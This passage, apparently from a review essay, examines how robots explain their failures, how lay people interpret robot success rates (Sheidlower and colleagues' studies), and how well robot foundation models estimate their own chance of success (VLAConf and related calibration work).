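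Besch and colleagues wrote 40 test episodes and ran each one three times. The program correctly explained every case of an undetected object and 79% of cases in which a condition for the action was missing. It suggested a suitable recovery in 78% of cases. Many of the wrong explanations came from obscure names in the robot's records. For example, a kitchen cabinet was listed under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took to be a bag. With a short dictionary of such names, accuracy on missing conditions rose to 92%. A model that saw only the camera image and some general background did considerably worse in every test, so the explanations depended on the robot's records.

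These figures measure whether the explanations were correct, as judged by one of the researchers and a language model. The researchers also operated the real robot themselves and leave a study with users to future work. Such a study should include users who are mistaken. If someone insists that a closed microwave is open, the program will apparently accept this, and the robot's correct record will become wrong.

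The method also needs records that a program can search. A typical robot foundation model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without a list of known objects or of the conditions for each action. Even the wheelchair robot's records can't show that a cup will slip out of its gripper. Besch and colleagues also leave to future work actions that are possible in theory but fail in practice.

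### What people make of success rates

For a foundation model, researchers most often publish the success rate, the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. Sheidlower and colleagues tested whether people without a background in robotics can use success rates. They collected 16 tasks from published evaluations of three robot models. In most, a robot arm moved an object around a toy or real kitchen. For each task, they had the real success rate, a video of a success and, unless the robot had always succeeded, a video of a failure.

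They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who didn't finish or repeatedly failed attention checks. The other 101 saw all 16 tasks, each with a different combination of four kinds of information, from none to all four. The table shows the four kinds of information for one request, to move a bottle of green tea to the refrigerator door. It also shows how many participants agreed afterwards that each kind was useful for deciding whether to use the robot.

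| Kind of information | Green tea example | Found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | 1 in 5, or 20% | 79% |
| Estimated failure | Trying to pick up something else | 63% |
| Real success rate on a similar task | 4 in 5, or 80%, for a can of soup | 84% |
| Real failure on a similar task | Grasping the can, then halting | 71% |

Participants read the request and the information, looked at a still image of the robot, and rated their agreement with statements such as "I am confident the robot will be able to successfully perform this task." They then watched the robot succeed or fail.

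Each kind of information made people feel better informed, and success rates did so more than descriptions of failures. Higher success rates also made people more comfortable with having the robot do the task in their home. Descriptions of failures did not, but this isn't a flaw, because reading that a robot may drop a pan lid shouldn't make anyone more comfortable.

The researchers counted "agree" and "strongly agree" on the confidence statement as predicting success, and every other answer as predicting failure. Only the estimated success rate significantly improved the accuracy of these predictions, to 61.9%. That is still lower than the accuracy of always predicting success (about 66%) or of predicting success only when the estimated rate was above 50% (about 76%).

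The scoring probably made people look worse at predicting than they were. Someone who answered "neutral" about a task with an 80% success rate was counted as predicting failure, and so was wrong four times out of five. But a person can think success is likely without being confident of it, and Sheidlower and colleagues acknowledge that participants never made an explicit prediction. They also worry that people may have been overconfident, because the robot's estimated success rate averaged only about 76% when people were most confident. However, only one of the 16 tasks had a rate above 80%, so people had few chances to be confident about tasks with higher rates. Asking participants for the chance of success as a percentage would have shown both how well they predicted and whether they were overconfident.

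More worryingly, figures in the paper's appendix show that a similar task's success rate was a very poor guide to the requested task's, yet people rated this information as the most useful of all, and several called it real-world evidence. The two rates differed by an average of 30 percentage points. Predicting success whenever the similar task's rate was above 50% would have been right only 49% of the time, compared with 66% for always predicting success. Three members of the researchers' lab had chosen the similar tasks by the skills involved, and closing an oven door (80% success) is a sensible match for pushing down a toaster lever (20%). With only 16 tasks, the poor match may be partly bad luck. Still, 19 participants wrote that the value of real data depended on how similar the task was, which is difficult to judge even for people who work with robots.

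Thirty-one participants preferred real data and 30 preferred estimates. When asked what else would help, participants most often wanted more of the same kinds of information, followed by details of the robot's physical abilities, such as its strength and what it can sense. Others wanted to know how fast it works, how bad a failure could be and whether it can recover from one.

The researchers also ran a smaller study in the lobby of a university building, where 14 people watched a real arm put cans of soup on a shelf. It usually succeeded, but regularly missed the can, dropped it or pushed it into the shelf. The arm ran a program trained only for this task, not a foundation model. Most people again found all four kinds of information useful, with no significant differences between the kinds, though a study of 14 people can detect only large differences. Their concerns were more practical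 than those of the online participants. They asked how much space the robot takes up, and one worried about a can landing on a ceramic tile floor. The researchers didn't test whether participants could predict what the arm would do.

### Can robots estimate their own success?

The "estimates" in the online study were the robots' actual results. This was a reasonable way to find out how people use good estimates, but a robot facing a new request has no such results.

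A good forecast of a robot's performance seems to help the people supervising it. In the online study *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), people supervised a robot navigating a grid and could switch between steering it and letting it drive itself. When they saw the robot's assessment of its own ability beforehand, their trust matched its ability better and they performed better at the task.

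Forecasts are harder to get right for foundation models. A robot's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured calibration for four models that turn images and instructions into movements. These models choose each movement from a list of options and give every option a probability, so they used the average probability of the chosen options as the robot's confidence in the whole task. They tested this measure on simulated household tasks, with 500 trials for each set of ten tasks.

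The models' confidence before the first movement often matched their success rate poorly. In the models tracked through whole tasks, the match improved until about halfway and then got worse, because a model can have high confidence in its next movement even when it is unlikely to complete the task. For example, after knocking over a bottle, it may still have high confidence about where to move its hand next. Rewording the instruction in 20 ways and averaging the confidence across the versions reduced the calibration error by up to about 40% for one model, but had smaller effects on the others.

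Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, estimate success from how closely the current situation resembles successful demonstrations. They use an ingenious way of counting. Each moment in the demonstrations gets a list of random labels, each either +1 or −1, and a small network learns to predict them. If much the same moment occurs n times, the network's best answer is the average of n random labels, and the expected square of that average is 1/n. A moment that occurs once gives 1, and one that occurs 100 times gives 0.01, so a large output means that the situation is unfamiliar. The network also takes account of how far the task has got, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after a lift. The estimated chance of success is

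1 / (1 + exp(αu − β))

where u is the average or highest output so far. The researchers set α and β using past attempts that they had labelled as successes or failures.

A constant forecast, which gives the robot's average success rate every time, was better calibrated than VLAConf, with an error of 0.017 compared with 0.062. But the constant forecast is the same for every attempt, so despite its good calibration it gives the robot's owner no idea when to step in. Given one failed attempt and one successful one, VLAConf rated the failed attempt as riskier about 88% of the time, while the constant forecast can do no better than chance.

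The 88% figure is for estimates made while the robot was already moving. An owner deciding whether to make a request needs an estimate beforehand, and those were much less accurate. The table shows the forecasts' average squared error on simulated tasks. The constant forecast's error is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate.

| Robot model | Success rate | Constant forecast | VLAConf before starting | VLAConf halfway |
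|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 78.2% | 0.170 | 0.161 | 0.107 |
| π0.5 | 91.3% | 0.079 | 0.082 | 0.067 |

VLAConf's predictions before the robot started were barely more accurate than quoting the average success rate for one model, and slightly less accurate for the other. On a real arm, over 151 attempts at three tasks, its squared errors were also higher than those from quoting each task's final success rate: 0.053 against 0.038 for putting a cup on a table, 0.155 against 0.153 for putting a toy duck in a cooker, and 0.271 against 0.250 for folding a towel. The final success rates were known only in hindsight, but always predicting 50% for the towel, which the robot folded in 24 of 48 attempts, would also have given an error of 0.250.

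VLAConf also makes the plausible assumption that familiar situations are safer. However, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), unfamiliar camera images alone are not a reliable sign of failure in modern general-purpose robots. Warning signs also differ between robots. *Foresight* (2026), a paper on detecting failures during a task, gives the example of a robot that must pick up a toy lion and then a banana. Some robots fail once they have missed the lion, while another picks up the banana and then goes back for the lion. A detector trained only on robots of the first kind may classify this recovery as a failure.

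More fundamentally, these estimates depend on past attempts. The models in both calibration studies had been trained on the kinds of task they attempted, and VLAConf needs labelled successes and failures to set α and β. Robots also do worst on new requests. In the simulated tests of *RoboLab* (2026), general-purpose robots had low success rates outside their training, and did worse when the instructions were more abstract or the task was longer. An owner's request to tidy up combines an abstract instruction with a long task.

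A robot could also estimate its chance of success by simulating the attempt first. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a model that takes a camera image and a robot's planned movements and generates a video of what would happen. Another AI model then judges whether the robot succeeded. For six general-purpose robot policies, with 90 sessions each, the predicted success rates were almost perfectly correlated with the real ones (r = 0.983). However, this result compares only six averages. A forecast could get a robot's average exactly right and still be wrong about which sessions would fail, and an owner making a single request needs to know whether the robot is likely to succeed at that request.

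### How often a robot fails, and where

Even a perfectly accurate success rate leaves out much of what an owner needs to know. In Sheidlower and colleagues' set of tasks, the robot had an 80% success rate both for moving a banana from the stove to the sink and for moving a pot the same way. When it failed, it either picked up nothing, in the banana task, or pushed the pot around on the stove and towards the edge. Someone with both descriptions could leave the robot alone with the banana and stand by for the pot. The study's measure of prediction didn't capture this benefit, because it counted only whether people foresaw success or failure, not whether they knew what would go wrong.

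A rate also combines situations that may be very different. Suppose the delivery robot makes 900 trips in daylight with 2 failures, and 100 at dusk with 18. Its overall success rate is 98%, and an owner who knows only this will send it out at dusk without concern, even though its success rate then is 82%. Similarly, the participants in the Pong study who read only that the program won 95% of its games were not told which situations led to its losses.

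Examples, by contrast, don't show how often a failure happens. A clip of the robot driving into someone in dark clothing shows the owner where the danger is, but not whether this happens on one evening in five or one in five thousand. People may also give too much weight to a single vivid failure, as when one staged mistake with a plastic bottle sharply lowered their bets on a robot arm. Sheidlower and colleagues showed their videos only after people had answered the questions about the coming attempt, so their study can't show whether a clip would have helped more than a rate, or whether people do best with both.

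The natural compromise is to give a separate success rate for each kind of situation, with a description or clip of the usual failure. Someone first has to notice that a condition such as dusk matters, which critical states or a written summary might help them do. Separate rates also require far more testing than robots usually get. For 11 of the 16 tasks in the online study, the success rate came from only five attempts. Four successes out of five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%, and dividing those five attempts between day and dusk would leave too few to give a useful rate for either.
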